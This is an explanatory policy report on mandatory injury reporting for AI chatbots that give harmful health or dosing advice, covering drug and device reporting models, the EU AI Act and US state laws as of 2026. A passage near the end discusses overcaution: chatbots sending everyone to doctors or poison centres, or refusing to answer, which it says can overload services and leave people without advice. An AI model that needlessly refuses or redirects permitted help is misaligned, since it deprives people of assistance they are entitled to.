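| Device reports | The device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so (30 days) | The company learns of an injury, or finds a dangerous answer in its logs |
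| Consumer product reports | A defect could create a substantial hazard (24 hours) | A model version repeatedly gives the same dangerous advice |

The first two systems start with use of the product, so they can produce a rate. The other three start with a suspected problem and are better at revealing serious or unusual harm.

Drug companies have to report a serious, unexpected event even if they doubt that the drug caused it. That rule would suit AI, because a company could rarely prove that an answer led to an injury. A rule like the one for medical device malfunctions would also cover dangerous answers that hadn't yet hurt anyone. A chatbot may give too many such answers to report individually, so a monthly count for each type of error and model version would be more practical.

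### The law at the end of 2026

No US law appears to require a company to report an individual poisoning that followed a general-purpose chatbot's advice. One EU reporting duty might apply.

| Law | Starting date | Would it cover one serious poisoning? |
|---|---|---|
| US medical device reporting | Already in force | Not while general chatbots fall outside device regulation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | August 2026 on paper, December 2027 or later in practice | Probably not for a general chatbot |
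| EU AI Act, most powerful models | August 2025 | Possibly |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 2027 | No |

Whether US law treats a product as a medical device depends largely on what the company intends it for. Software sold to diagnose or treat a disease can be a medical device, but OpenAI tells users in its terms not to rely on ChatGPT for either. According to an opinion article published by the Alberta Medical Association, even ChatGPT Health, which can read a user's medical records, is outside the Food and Drug Administration's jurisdiction, and no safety monitoring is required after its release. The agency does not appear to have changed this position by early December 2026.

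In Europe, the European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. The AI Act as a whole has applied since August 2, 2026, according to *Article 113*. But the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply until December 2, 2027, for systems with listed uses. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set these dates in July 2026. For now, the duty to report applies to few systems, if any.

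Most chatbots will probably be exempt even after those dates. The listed uses include sorting emergency patients by urgency, but general chatbots are not sold for that purpose, although people use them to decide whether to go to a hospital.

The more relevant duty applies to providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". They must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. If such a provider learned that someone in France had died after following its model's dosing advice, it might well have to report the death. The Commission has said a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

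These reports will not produce a public count. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has to combine or publish them, and a company can report only what it learns. The AI Office is at least well placed to combine them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it alone now supervises systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and AI inside very large search engines. It could therefore oversee both ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries.

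The California and New York laws apply to a few developers of advanced models and cover catastrophes, security breaches and loss of control over a model. California defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident, so separate dosing errors would not meet the definition even if there were thousands of them.

Another California law requires companion chatbot operators to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. The law concerns suicide rather than poisoning, but it shows that a state can require such counts without collecting users' conversations.

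More state laws may follow. Legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot-specific bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). New Jersey's A5607, still in committee in mid-November, would treat chatbots as consumer products and could make companies liable for injuries even if they had taken all reasonable care. As Giella describes it, the bill would make it easier to sue but would not create a duty to report injuries. The final scope of such laws is uncertain because technology companies are trying to get some of their main products exempted, as McQue reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026).

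### Should companies have to report injuries?

Reiter argues that governments should require companies to report safety problems with chatbots and make it easy for users to report them too, perhaps by extending existing product safety systems. Ruani, in *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist*, asks why drugs, cars and food have safety systems but AI health advice does not. Ruani cites an Alan Turing Institute survey in which 88% of people in the UK said the government should be able to stop unsafe AI products. This shows support for regulation in general, but the survey may not have asked about reporting injuries.

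Privacy is the most obvious objection. To find injuries, a company would have to search conversations about overdoses, pregnancies and drug use, and people might stop being honest with a chatbot if they knew this. But companies already scan health conversations for factual errors, and a report would not need to include the conversation, because the model version, month, substance, type of error and person's age group would usually be enough. For rare substances, even these details might identify someone, so a regulator would have to restrict access to some reports.

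A second worry is that weak reports would make the serious ones hard to find. If one in 100,000 of the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each day complained of an injury, OpenAI would receive 400 complaints a day. A regulator could require individual reports only for deaths and hospital stays, and totals for everything else. But summary reporting can keep information from the public. For about 20 years, the US Food and Drug Administration let some medical device manufacturers file summaries that the public could not see. When it ended the program in 2019, it released more than five million previously hidden reports.

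Companies cannot know whether an answer caused an injury, and they could also object to reporting on those grounds. Drug companies are in the same position, and regulators treat their reports as suspicions to investigate. Uncertainty about the cause is a much stronger reason not to publish company totals as a safety ranking. A company that followed up its users carefully would find more injuries than one that never asked, and would look more dangerous.

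The most serious objection is that mandatory reports could make AI answers too cautious. If companies had to report injuries but not needless referrals, their safest course would be to send everyone to a doctor or a poison center. The surge in France shows how extra calls can overload a service with one telephone line. Refusing to answer can also do harm, because some people will take the substance anyway without any advice. Companies should therefore also report how often they send people to poison centers and how many of those referrals were unnecessary, as estimated by a toxicologist from a random sample.

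A duty to report that begins only when a company learns of an injury also gives the company a reason not to look for injuries. McGregor similarly notes that companies need records of accidents to improve their products, but that the same records can be used against them in court. Legal protection for the reports might help, though it could make it harder for injured people to get compensation. A more direct solution would be to require every large company to follow up a random sample of users who asked about exposures, using the same questions and an independent research team. A company could not then lower its injury count by failing to look for injuries, and the results would include people who were not harmed.
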